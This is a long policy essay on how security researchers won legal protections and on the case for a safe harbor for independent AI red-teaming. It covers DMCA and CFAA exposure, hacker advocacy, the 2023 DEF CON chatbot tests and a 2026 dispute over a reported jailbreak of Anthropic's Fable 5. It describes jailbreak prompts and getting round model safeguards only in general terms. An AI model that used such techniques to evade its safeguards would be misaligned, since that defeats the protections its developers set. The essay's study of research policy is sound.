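# Security researchers as a constituency in AI policy, and the case for a legal safe harbor for testing AI models

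## What security researchers do and which laws reach them

Security researchers look for flaws in software and devices. Some work for the manufacturer or a firm it hired. Many others are academics, consultants or hobbyists who test products on their own initiative, report what they find and often publish it. *Cybersecurity Research Shouldn't Be a Crime*, a policy brief from the Washington think tank New America, gives the example of Peloton, which makes internet-connected exercise bikes. Without researchers at the firm Pen Test Partners, outsiders might still be able to access riders' private data.

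A security researcher and an attacker may send the same malformed input to the same machine, and several United States laws apply to that act regardless of motive. Over almost three decades, security researchers have won exceptions and assurances that depend on motive. Since 2023, people who probe AI models have been asking for similar ones.

### The vocabulary

CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviors that lets someone violate a written or unwritten security policy. Many vulnerabilities come from programming errors, but they can also come from a careless setting or from two systems interacting in a way neither designer foresaw. An exploit is software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. Attackers use exploits to break in, but researchers often write them only to prove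 that a flaw is real.

The Department of Justice defined good-faith security research in 2022 as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harming anyone. The findings must be used mainly to improve the safety of the class of devices or online services the computer belongs to, or of the people who use them. The definition doesn't depend on the researcher's degrees or employer, or on the company's prior permission. Someone who finds a flaw and then extorts the owner does not qualify, even if they call it research.

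AI red teaming means testing an AI system adversarially to find harmful, insecure or unwanted behavior. The term comes from security, where a red team is a group that an organization authorizes to imitate an attacker. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that the AI field uses the term more broadly, to cover many more kinds of flaw and to include testing by outsiders, with or without the company's consent. These outsiders are called independent researchers if the company did not employ, hire or select them. Some AI companies invite outside testers to try a model before release, but those testers are not independent in this sense, and they already have permission.

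Much of what AI red teamers look for falls outside CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability. A chatbot that shows one customer another customer's messages fits the definition because it violates a security policy. But red teamers also look for flaws that involve no break-in, such as a chatbot giving women worse career advice or reciting a novel page by page. Research on bias, harmful output, copied text and similar problems is usually called trustworthiness research. The term appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), a recommendation on whether to exempt such research from part of copyright law. One study in the Office's record tested prompts on thirteen topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, including hate speech, malware, political lobbying and health advice. The Office noted that the researchers' methods hardly changed from topic to topic.

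The distinction between security and trustworthiness is an awkward basis for legal protection because the same actions can fall on either side of it. Existing protections still rely on it. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, both the legal protections and companies' own reporting policies generally exclude flaws unrelated to security.

### Three sources of legal exposure

The first is copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, forbids bypassing a digital lock, such as encryption, that controls access to a copyrighted work. Copyright protects software, so a law about piracy also applies to people who take apart routers and medical devices. Bypassing the lock is a violation even if the researcher copies nothing. Anyone injured by the violation can sue. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management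 Systems*, the official text of that chapter of the law, the plaintiff can ask for $200 to $2,500 per act instead of proving actual losses. Prosecutors must also show that the person acted willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. That would exclude most academics, but perhaps not a consultant who sells her findings.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) poses a separate legal risk. It forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding the authorization one has. "Computer" is defined broadly enough that the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, includes smart appliances and fitness trackers. Like Section 1201, the CFAA allows both prosecutions and private suits. A private plaintiff must show one of several kinds of harm listed in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, one of which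 is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. "Loss" includes what the owner reasonably spent on responding to the intrusion and assessing the damage. So a researcher who damages nothing could, in principle, still cause a $5,000 loss if the owner notices the intrusion and spends that much investigating it.

Contract law is the third kind of law that reaches researchers. Anyone who opens an account or installs a program usually accepts terms of service, which the company can enforce. AI companies' terms incorporate a usage policy, a list of things users may not ask a model to do. Longpre and colleagues point out that breaking the usage policy breaks the contract, after which the company may terminate the account or sue. No legislature debated these rules, the company can rewrite them, and a regulator cannot waive them. At a Copyright Office hearing in April 2024, a speaker for Joint Creators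 II, a group that opposed an exemption for AI research, correctly said that the Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability."

Other laws, such as export controls, sometimes come up, but New America traces researchers' fear of legal threats, lawsuits and criminal penalties largely to the CFAA and the DMCA. When such fear leads people to drop lawful work because they can't be sure it is lawful, lawyers call this a chilling effect. Chilling effects are hard to measure because a project that nobody started leaves no court records.

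### Who can offer protection, and whom it binds

A safe harbor is a rule or promise that people will not be punished for conduct that meets stated conditions. How much protection it gives depends on who made it.

Congress can write a safe harbor into a statute, which then binds courts, prosecutors and private plaintiffs. The DMCA has had an exception for security testing since 1998, but it requires authorization from the computer's owner or operator, so it doesn't protect a researcher who tests someone else's machine without permission.

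Regulators can grant exemptions where Congress has given them the power. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's recommendation, may lift the Section 1201 ban for particular kinds of work. An exemption protects against private suits and prosecutions, but only under that ban. The current exemption for good-faith security research took effect in October 2024 and lasts three years. Its text in the Federal Register (2024) states that people who qualify may still be liable under the CFAA and other laws.

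The Department of Justice's 2022 charging policy offers even weaker protection. It directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Because the policy binds only federal prosecutors, a state prosecutor can still apply state law, and a company can still bring a civil suit. The department can also change the policy without asking Congress, as it did in 2022 when it replaced its 2014 policy.

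A company may also make its own promise to researchers, often as part of a vulnerability disclosure policy, which states publicly what outsiders may test and how to report what they find. Longpre and colleagues distinguish two such promises: a legal safe harbor, in which the company promises not to sue good-faith researchers, and a technical safe harbor, in which it promises not to suspend their accounts. Either promise binds only the company that makes it. HackerOne, a firm that runs flaw-reporting programs for other companies, told the Copyright Office that the owner of an AI system may welcome outside testing while businesses that run the system on their own platforms have made no such offer.

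### A router and a chatbot

Suppose a researcher buys a home router to find out whether a stranger could take control of it. The manufacturer has encrypted the router's software, so she must break the encryption to read it. She then tests whether a chatbot that runs on an AI company's servers will produce dangerous or discriminatory answers. She opens an account and writes jailbreak prompts, which are worded to make the model answer requests it is supposed to refuse.

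| Exposure | The router | The chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Digital locks (Section 1201) | The ban covers breaking the encryption. The 2024 exemption lifts it, because she lawfully acquired the device and is doing good-faith security research. | The U.S. Copyright Office thinks the ban probably does not reach prompts that she types from a valid account. Hacking the login system would be another matter. |
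| Unauthorized access (CFAA) | Little exposure on her own router, since she can authorize herself. Much more if she moves on to the manufacturer's servers or a neighbor's router. | The company owns the computers and decides who may use them. Her account gives her some authorization, and a dispute would turn on how much. |
| Contract | The software license may forbid taking the program apart, and the exemption does not change that. | The terms of service probably forbid much of what she is doing. |
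| Loss of access | None. The manufacturer cannot take the router back. | The company can close her account. |

The risk in the last row may matter most, even though it isn't a legal one. A router manufacturer that wants to stop research has to hire lawyers and persuade a judge, but an AI company can simply close the researcher's account, leaving the researcher to persuade the company to reopen it. Longpre and colleagues report that companies have suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Losing an account can also disrupt a researcher's other studies that depend on it. In 2024, the Copyright Office concluded that the companies' control of their closed systems was inhibiting the research, with or without Section 1201.

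CERT/CC distinguishes a product, such as a model of router, from an instance of it, such as one particular router. The researcher tests a router she owns and learns about every router of that model. But she has no chatbot of her own to test, and she can't observe one from outside, as people who study social media sometimes can. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from the university's institute for AI, notes that what a chatbot writes is not public and that access requires an account, which the company can restrict.

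Much security research outside AI also concerns systems the researcher does not own, such as websites and cloud services, and their operators can shut her out too. Some AI developers, however, publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with the hardware can test a copy without an account. Longpre and colleagues found that independent testing was concentrated on Meta's open models for this reason. They also say that researchers would rather test deployed systems with millions of users, where a flaw does harm immediately.

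AI changes what researchers test for. The Justice Department's 2022 policy fits a researcher looking for a flaw that exposes other users' messages well, since it covers online services as well as devices. If she is checking whether a chatbot treats people differently according to their ethnicity, she is not testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability", and the policy's definition of good-faith research may not cover her. Her risk of federal prosecution still looks small, because the same policy says that violating an access restriction in a website's terms is not enough by itself to justify federal charges. She could still face civil claims or lose her account.

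### Researchers as a constituency

A group becomes a constituency in policymaking when its members share an interest, have organizations that can advocate for it, and have enough standing that officials consult them or take up their cause.

Security researchers meet that description fairly well. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, set out to learn from researchers what obstacles they faced. Its white paper, CDT (2017), sorted the policy debates into four topics: the CFAA, the DMCA and related laws; the conduct of prosecutors; the reporting of flaws, including programs that pay for reports; and whether researchers could agree on ethical lines they would not cross. The last topic suggests that researchers expect to bargain, because people who ask for trust have to be able to say what they would refuse to do. Researchers have also lobbied for themselves. The computer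 scientists Felten and Halderman petitioned the Copyright Office to remove several limits from the existing security exemption, including a requirement to work in a "controlled environment."

Organization and standing helped security researchers get a hearing for a copyright exemption covering AI research. The Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group for security research, joined academics in sending the Copyright Office testimony and draft language for a safe harbor. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote to the office in favor of protection. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the office must consult by law, also supported enabling AI trustworthiness research. The Librarian of Congress still denied the exemption. Even a group with standing has to show that the law in question is what obstructs its work.

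Independent AI researchers are less settled as a group than security researchers. They do share an interest, since more than 350 researchers and advocates, by Stanford HAI's count, signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbor. But they have borrowed much of their organization from security, and their field is harder to define. Researchers who study racial stereotypes in chatbots and those who study malware face the same terms of service, but they may not agree on what counts as a flaw. Opponents in the copyright proceeding objected to this lack of clear boundaries, calling the proposed purposes "effectively without any limit at all."

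It remains an open question whether these researchers need protection like that which security researchers have won. If they do, it matters whether the main threat is a lawsuit, prosecution or a closed account, because Congress, the Copyright Office, the Justice Department and the companies differ in their power over each.

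## How hackers organized to influence policy

On May 19, 1998, seven members of the L0pht, a hacker group from Cambridge, Massachusetts, testified before the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs. They gave their names as Mudge, Weld Pond, Kingpin, Space Rogue, Brian Oblivion, John Tan and Stefan Von Neumann. In the committee's official transcript, *Weak Computer Security in Government* (1998), the chairman, Fred Thompson, accepts the pseudonyms because of the sensitivity of the group's work and calls the L0pht a "hacker think tank." Decipher (2025), a security news site, traces the invitation to press coverage of the group and to people in Washington who told lawmakers the L0pht might be worth hearing from.

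The testimony is famous for the claim that the seven could make the Internet unusable for the whole country within 30 minutes. Mudge said that one of them could do it alone. CBS News' report on the hearing, *Hackers*, noted that Internet security experts thought such claims might be exaggerated.

Mudge also asked for changes in the law to hold software makers liable when insecure products failed and to lift the government's limits on exporting cryptography. He said those limits discouraged companies from building encryption into their products. He hoped the hearing would begin an "ongoing dialogue between the government and hacker groups such as ourselves."

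The senators were friendly, but little came of these requests. Five months later Congress passed the DMCA, which made some work like the L0pht's legally riskier. The government did relax its cryptography rules by 2000, but software companies and civil liberties lawyers had been pressing for that change for years, and one morning of testimony deserves little of the credit. The Washington Post's *These hackers warned the Internet would become a security disaster. Nobody listened* (2015) described the hearing as an unheeded warning.

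The L0pht gained standing because senators treated its hackers as expert witnesses. The National Security Archive (2019) calls the hearing the Senate's first on cybersecurity, although Senator John Glenn said that morning that a subcommittee had held similar hearings two years earlier.

### From subculture to profession

The hearing came in the middle of a longer change, which Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats* (2022) reconstructs from archives and dozens of interviews. They argue that hackers turned themselves from suspects into employable experts during the 1990s in two ways.

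Hackers organized in part to negotiate rules for full disclosure, the practice of publishing flaws openly. Publication pressured companies that would otherwise have done nothing. Mudge told senators that many vendors fixed their products only after the L0pht published the flaws, because ignoring them was cheaper.

Hackers also worked on their image through publicity stunts and cooperation with journalists. They popularized the idea of hats. A white hat works within the law, a black hat outside it and a gray hat somewhere between. The labels were crude, but they let officials and employers deal with some hackers without seeming to approve of all of them. These efforts were already working by the time of the hearing. People in the military and in corporate security departments were running L0phtCrack, the group's program for cracking Windows passwords, against their own passwords, and Mudge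 was about to teach courses at the National Security Agency.

Not everyone in the underground gained legitimacy. In *Security by Spectacle*, the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk on the report, Coleman credits "a select group of hackers" with winning it. Coleman and Goerzen recount elsewhere that these hackers went on to audit software, help write disclosure procedures and develop bug bounties. They also gained employers and customers. Much of the money for researchers' advocacy now comes from companies whose products researchers test.

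### The organizations and who pays for them

DEF CON, a hacker convention that Jeff Moss founded in 1993, brings tens of thousands of people to Las Vegas each summer. It is mainly a meeting place, where officials go to recruit, explain themselves and hear complaints, and other groups go to find volunteers.

I Am The Cavalry, which Joshua Corman and Nicholas Percoco started in 2013, focuses on technology that can injure people when it fails, such as cars and medical devices. Its name refers to the founders' view that no one else was coming to the rescue. In 2014 the group published an open letter asking carmakers to adopt five safety practices, including working with outsiders who report flaws. People from the same circle help run Hackers on the Hill, which takes researchers to meet members of Congress and their staff. The visits are meant to ensure that staff who later have to draft a bill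 on hacking know a hacker to call, though they rarely produce a document.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group founded in 1990, represents security researchers in court. In 2008 three students planned a DEF CON talk on weaknesses in the Boston subway's fare cards, and the transit authority got a court order blocking it. EFF lawyers represented the students, and another judge lifted the order ten days later, after the convention had ended. University law clinics do similar work on a smaller scale. Law students, supervised by practicing lawyers, advise researchers for free and write filings for them, including many to the Copyright Office.

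The Hacking Policy Council, formed in 2023, resembles a trade association. It comments on proposed rules and drafts legal language for officials to use. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund began at the same time and helps pay for lawyers when someone faces legal action over good-faith research.

disclose.io supplies model text, in the form of open-source wording for companies' vulnerability disclosure policies. Its blog, *Running With Scissors* (2026), describes a tool that generates such policies and a public archive of legal threats against researchers. The archive could matter a good deal, since advocates have always struggled to document a chilling effect.

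| Organization | Who pays | Whom it speaks for |
|---|---|---|
| DEF CON | Attendees, through admission fees | Nobody officially |
| I Am The Cavalry | Volunteers, mostly with their own time | People whose safety depends on connected devices |
| Hackers on the Hill | Volunteers | The researchers who take part |
| EFF | Mostly individual donors, with some foundation money | Its clients, and technology users in general |
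| University law clinics | Universities, endowments and grants | Whichever clients they accept |
| Hacking Policy Council | Member companies | Its members, who at the start were Google, Intel, the consultancy Luta Security and the bounty platforms Bugcrowd, HackerOne and Intigriti |
| disclose.io | Volunteers; Bugcrowd backed its launch | People who report flaws, and organizations that want the reports |
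| Security Research Legal Defense Fund | Donors, beginning with Google | Individual researchers whose cases it accepts |

The same few people appear in several rows. Casey Ellis founded Bugcrowd, helped create disclose.io and joined the board of the defense fund in 2026. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, was involved in both of the export-control disputes below. A network this small can respond to a government decision within days, and officials know whom to consult. In 2026, Leonard Bailey of the Justice Department gave a keynote at a hacker conference on how the community had helped bring about the department's charging policy.

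### The campaign over "intrusion software"

The best-known test of this network began outside the United States. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member then controls exports of the listed items under its own law. In 2013, several European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it on dissidents. That December, the members added tools related to "intrusion software" to the lists.

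The controls defined intrusion software, roughly, as software designed to evade monitoring or defeat a device's protections, and then extract data, alter it, or make the device run instructions from outside. They covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate such software, and the technology for developing it, which in export law includes know-how, but not the software itself. Spyware fits the definition, but so do many exploits written by researchers, and explaining to a vendor how an exploit works could count as exporting that know-how.

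In May 2015, the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to put the controls into effect and gave the public two months to comment. The draft required a license for exports to every country except Canada. Under a principle called "deemed export," showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. An American researcher might have needed a license to report a flaw to a German manufacturer, or to discuss it with an Indian colleague in the same office.

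The controls drew hundreds of comments, most of them hostile. *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's newsletter, reports that Google and Facebook objected that the controls would restrict penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system), the sharing of information about threats, and bug bounties. Google warned that it might need thousands of licenses. Researchers gave export officials examples and explained that sending exploit code across a border to get a flaw fixed was routine. More than a hundred members of Congress then wrote to the White House, and House subcommittees held a hearing in January 2016.

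Commerce never adopted the draft, but it couldn't drop the subject because the United States had agreed to the 2013 list. In 2016 the government asked the other members for new wording, and Moussouris joined the American delegation as a technical expert. The first round of talks changed little. In December 2017 the members agreed that the controls on technology would not apply to vulnerability disclosure or to responding to cyber incidents. The United States did not issue its own rule until 2021, when it added an exception for much ordinary security work.

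*Policy Pulse* credits the outcome to experts "who got in the room." This is partly fair, since the exemptions follow a distinction that export officials had not drawn themselves. But the researchers also had the support of some of the world's largest technology companies, and no one can say how they would have done alone. They also had a published draft to criticize and a deadline for doing so.

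The delay did Americans little harm because the draft never took effect, but researchers in countries that promptly adopted the 2013 controls had to follow them. In 2015, Hewlett-Packard withdrew as a sponsor of a hacking contest in Tokyo because Japan's version was difficult to comply with.

### Testing chatbots at DEF CON

In August 2023 the AI Village, a volunteer group that runs events at DEF CON, invited the public to red-team chatbots. This was the hacker community's largest early venture into AI. The nonprofits Humane Intelligence and SeedAI helped organize the event, and the White House supported it. Eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, supplied models and agreed to the testing beforehand, so hackers did not need to campaign for it.

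Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and a list of challenges, and did not know whose model they were testing. Some challenges resembled security work, such as extracting a number the model had been told to keep secret. Others involved getting the model to state false facts or stereotype people. The organizers counted 2,244 participants and more than 17,000 conversations. They had recruited community college students and others with no hacking background, who could take part because the challenges relied mainly on plain English.

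The event showed that thousands of strangers could attack commercial models in public without any evident disaster. It is a weaker precedent for independent research. The developers had consented, the organizers had chosen the challenges, and the laptops came with access already set up, so no participant risked losing an account. A participant who continued the same experiments at home on her own subscription was covered only by the ordinary terms of service.

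### The Fable dispute of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, and Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards meant to keep people from using it for cyberattacks. The next confrontation began when red-teaming researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of those safeguards and told Anthropic.

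According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on June 11 during a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. On June 12 the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models. A source familiar with the company said the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes.

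The US government imposed export controls that evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time as 5:21 p.m. and says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

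Anthropic had asked Moussouris to review Amazon's report, and Kahn (2026) summarizes what she then published in *'Fix this code.' The three little words behind the U.S. government decision*. The technique had led Fable to find and repair flaws in software already known to contain them. Attackers could use the same ability to look for weaknesses, but defenders needed it every day, and she argued that trying to remove it would weaken the model for defense. She suggested protest T-shirts modeled on those of 1995, when opponents of the cryptography controls wore a few lines of encryption code and a notice that the shirt was a munition.

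On Sunday, June 14, security experts published the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, addressed to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led the effort, according to SC Media. Ortutay (2026), in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*, counted more than 100 signatories by the next day. The letter argued that other models, including a Chinese one with downloadable weights, could reproduce the behavior in the Amazon report, so the ban took a tool away from defenders without denying it to attackers. It also argued that if the government meant to regulate models, it should use scientific evaluations and a democratic rulemaking process, enforce the rules openly, and give companies time to fix problems.

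On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

#### Whether the letter mattered

The signatories seem to have been right on the technical point. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every other model tested could write code showing how to exploit one of them, as Fable had. Anthropic is an interested party, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also described the capabilities as, "by all accounts," not cutting-edge.

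It is much less clear that being right helped the signatories influence the government. Neither Anthropic's account of the settlement nor Lutnick's public statement mentions the letter, though this is weak evidence because officials seldom credit their critics. The settlement's terms are stronger evidence, and they went against the signatories' argument. Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. If the administration had accepted Moussouris's view, it would have had little reason to want that filter. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research.

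The letter's request for an open process was largely unmet. The two sides settled the matter in private, and *Policy Pulse* noted that the list of organizations cleared for Mythos in June was not public. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking." The letter may have helped by showing officials that security experts would not defend the ban, but the negotiation with Anthropic probably decided the outcome.

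While the dispute was still going on, *Policy Pulse* compared it to Wassenaar, but the differences are more instructive. In 2015, researchers had a draft rule, a comment period and two more years of talks in which to win an exemption that everyone could use. The 2026 order took effect immediately, and a set of commitments by one company ended it. Those commitments would not protect the next developer, or the next researcher who reports a jailbreak.

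The researchers' position had also changed. In the Wassenaar campaign, they defended their freedom to share their findings. In June 2026, the argument was mostly about access to a model as a tool for examining other software. The people who had tested the model itself worked for a very large company whose chief executive could raise the result with the White House. One line of the letter supported such testing, saying that its purpose was continuous improvement and "not to ban the technology." If reporting a minor jailbreak can take a product off the market, AI companies have a new reason to be wary of outside testers.

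### Who is missing, and where interests diverge

The open letter describes its signatories as "executives and technical leaders from across the United States and its allies." They include professors, a few policy specialists and members of the AI Village, but founders and security chiefs are prominent. Hobbyists rarely appear in this kind of advocacy. They have no employer to pay for a trip to Washington and no legal department to read a draft rule, and they may want to hide their identities from governments. Members of the L0pht could testify under pseudonyms in 1998, but an open letter carries weight because of its signatories' job titles.

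The June directive was aimed at foreign nationals, but the letter argued mostly from American interests: national infrastructure, competition with China, and the country's lead in AI. Those arguments suited a letter to the Commerce Secretary, but they meant that nobody argued on behalf of researchers in countries such as Brazil or Kenya for their own sake. The first organizations to regain access to Mythos were all American. *Policy Pulse* complained in late June that independent security researchers, wherever they lived, were not among the "vetted defenders" receiving early access to such models.

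AI researchers without a security background were welcome at DEF CON in 2023, but most of the standing organizations were built around flaws that let someone break into a system. Security advocates have a tactical reason to keep that focus, because a narrow request is easier to grant and officials already understand it. But a rule limited to security flaws would not help trustworthiness research. The two groups can cooperate, as they did at the Copyright Office, but the AI researchers still depend on an organization that they did not found and do not pay for.

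Vendors, bounty platforms and independent researchers all favor protecting good-faith research but disagree on the details. Independents want to test products without an invitation and to publish their findings if the vendor does nothing. Vendors would rather set the scope of the testing and the date of publication. Bounty platforms are intermediaries between the two, but vendors pay them, and they gain business when legal protection depends on going through an official program. The liability that Mudge asked for in 1998 would fall on software makers, so a council that software makers fund is unlikely to push for it.

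As part of its settlement, Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 for the company to review. HackerOne gains a customer, and Anthropic learns about problems early. Researchers whose findings concern something other than cybersecurity, or who want to publish whether or not Anthropic agrees, need protection from another source.

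## The copyright exemption for security research

The oldest legal protection American security researchers have won for themselves is an exemption from Section 1201, the ban on bypassing digital locks. They won a small part of it in 2006 and most of the rest between 2015 and 2021, and someone has to request it again every three years.

### What the law forbids and what it excuses

Section 1201 treats breaking a lock and supplying the means to break one as separate offenses.

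The ban on circumvention took effect in 2000. The official text published by the U.S. Copyright Office defines circumvention as decrypting a work or otherwise acting to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" a lock without the copyright owner's authority. The lock doesn't have to be strong, but in ordinary use it must require information or a process that the owner has authorized, such as a password or a decryption key.

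The ban on trafficking prohibits anyone from making, importing, selling or otherwise supplying a tool or service if its main purpose is circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the supplier markets it for circumvention. The ban also covers tools that defeat copy controls, which let a customer open a work but stop her from copying it.

Congress wrote several permanent exceptions into the statute, and three of them sound as if they should cover security research. One, for reverse engineering, lets a person who lawfully has a program bypass its lock to learn how to make another program work with it. The exception allows no other purpose, so it does not cover searching for flaws.

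The encryption research exception covers people who study weaknesses in encryption "applied to copyrighted works." They must first make a good-faith effort to get permission. A court then considers whether the researcher works, studies or has training in the field, and whether and when the researcher shared the findings with the copyright owner. The test of background puts self-taught hobbyists at a disadvantage. Many flaws, such as a bug in a car's brake controller, have nothing to do with encryption, so the exception doesn't cover research on them.

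The exception for security testing sounds the most relevant. It requires the owner's authorization, which a researcher who bought the machine can arguably give herself. But a court must also consider whether she used her findings "solely to promote the security of the owner or operator" or shared them directly with the developer, and publishing a warning for everyone else who owns the same model of machine does neither.

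The Copyright Office came to share much of this complaint. Its *Section 1201 Study* (2017) advised Congress to keep the law's basic structure but expand the exceptions for security and encryption research. The security company Rapid7 welcomed the study in *Copyright Office Calls for New Cybersecurity Researcher Protections* (2017). The company had called for removing the authorization requirement entirely, over the objections of commenters worried about intellectual property. Congress has not changed the exceptions.

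### Three cases from the early years

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a music industry group, invited the public to try to defeat several technologies it was considering for protecting songs, and offered a prize of up to $10,000. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, led a team that defeated the group's watermarks, which are inaudible signals hidden in a recording. The team gave up its claim to the prize because accepting it would have meant keeping the methods secret. In April 2001, shortly before the team was due to present its paper at a conference, the group's secretary, who was also an executive of the Recording Industry Association of America, warned Felten by letter that publication could expose the team to legal action under the DMCA.

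Felten's team withdrew the paper. The EFF then sued on their behalf, asking a court to declare that they could publish. The industry replied that it had never meant to sue, and the team presented the work that August. A judge dismissed the case in November because no real dispute remained. The court never ruled on whether the threat had any legal basis, so the next researcher to receive such a letter had no precedent to cite.

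Dmitry Sklyarov was a Russian programmer at ElcomSoft, a Moscow company whose software removed the restrictions on Adobe's electronic books. He described the weaknesses of e-book protection at DEF CON in July 2001, and FBI agents arrested him in Las Vegas the next day. He spent three weeks in jail. Adobe, which had complained to the FBI, withdrew its support for the prosecution after protests. Prosecutors let Sklyarov go home in December in return for his testimony, and a year later a jury acquitted ElcomSoft.

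The charges against Dmitry Sklyarov concerned a product that ElcomSoft sold, so they fell under the ban on trafficking, and no exemption that researchers have won since then would have protected him. Researchers are therefore only partly right to remember his arrest as a punishment for giving a talk. But foreign researchers had seen a conference speaker jailed over software that was legal where he wrote it, and some stayed away from American conferences afterward.

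The Sony case supported the researchers' argument more strongly because the harm fell on the public. In October 2005 the software engineer Mark Russinovich revealed that some Sony BMG music CDs installed a rootkit, code that conceals files from a computer's owner, on customers' Windows computers. Sony BMG used it to hide its copy protection, but it could also hide other people's malicious programs. Felten and his graduate student J. Alex Halderman had learned of the problem about a month earlier but did not disclose it while they consulted lawyers about the DMCA. During that month more customers put the discs into their computers.

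### How the rulemaking works

Congress thought the ban might block some lawful uses of copyrighted works, so it created a review every three years, which a House committee called a "fail-safe" mechanism. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the notice that opened the current cycle, describes the steps in the review.

1. **Petitions.** Anyone may ask for a new exemption or for the renewal of an existing one. A petition for a new exemption only describes the proposal, and the evidence comes later.
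2. **Proposed classes.** The Office sorts the new requests into classes, because the statute allows exemptions only for "a particular class of works." It publishes the classes together with a list of the exemptions it expects to renew.
3. **Three rounds of comments.** Supporters file their whole case, with evidence. Opponents answer. Supporters then reply, but may not raise anything new. Online hearings follow on points the Office still finds unclear.
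4. **The Register's recommendation.** The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration and writes a recommendation with draft text.
5. **The Librarian's rule.** The Librarian of Congress issues the final rule.

The last rulemaking took more than sixteen months. The Librarian of Congress granted two exemptions in 2000 and more than two dozen in 2024.

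In practice, whoever wants the exemption must produce the evidence for it. In its 2024 recommendation, the U.S. Copyright Office explains that the record must show that harm is more likely than not. Copyright must protect at least some of the works, and the proposed use must probably not infringe it. Section 1201 itself must prevent the use, rather than market trends or some other obstacle. The harm must have "distinct, verifiable and measurable impacts" now or within three years. The Office applies no "rule of doubt" in favor of petitioners, so a doubtful case fails.

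Until 2018, supporters had to prove all this again in every cycle or lose the exemption. The Office now has a shorter procedure for renewals. A petitioner writes a paragraph or two about the continuing need and swears that nothing material has changed. The Office then recommends renewal unless it receives "meaningful opposition," which requires evidence, not speculation, of new legal or factual developments that make the old record unreliable. A renewal petition cannot change the exemption's wording, so anyone who wants broader terms has to go through the full procedure.

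An exemption can also lapse because nobody petitions to renew it. In 2021 the Librarian granted an exemption that let disabled players adapt video games to other input devices, and the Copyright Office urged Congress to make it permanent. Nobody petitioned to renew it in the next cycle. The Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) records that the Register therefore could not recommend it, and it lapsed.

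### From music CDs to almost any device

Felten and Halderman raised the Sony rootkit with the Copyright Office, and in 2006 the Librarian of Congress granted the first exemption for security research. The exemption covered little beyond the Sony case. It allowed people to bypass protection on music CDs only to test, investigate or correct security flaws that the protection created in personal computers.

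In the next cycle, Halderman asked for an exemption covering many kinds of work. In 2010 the Librarian granted one only for video games on personal computers, after evidence that a widely used game protection system had exposed players' machines to attack. The 2006 exemption for CDs lapsed. The video game exemption lapsed in 2012, and researchers had no security exemption for the next three years.

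Under these narrow grants, researchers could get an exemption for a product only after somebody had shown it was dangerous, but showing that might require breaking its digital lock.

Academics sought an exemption again in the 2015 rule, with proposals that did not depend on one scandal. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, proposed an exemption for good-faith work on malfunctions and security flaws in programs, databases and devices. Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Felten, Halderman and Nadia Heninger filed a related proposal. Other petitioners asked for exemptions for research on cars and on medical devices.

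The Librarian granted a general but heavily conditional exemption for good-faith security research. It covered consumer products (including voting machines), motor vehicles, and implanted medical devices and their monitors if no patient was using them. The research had to take place in a "controlled environment." According to the text that Rapid7 (2015) published, it also could not violate "any applicable law," such as the CFAA. Researchers had to wait a year before starting, except on voting machines, which gave safety and environmental regulators time to prepare. CircleID (2016) announced the end of the wait that November.

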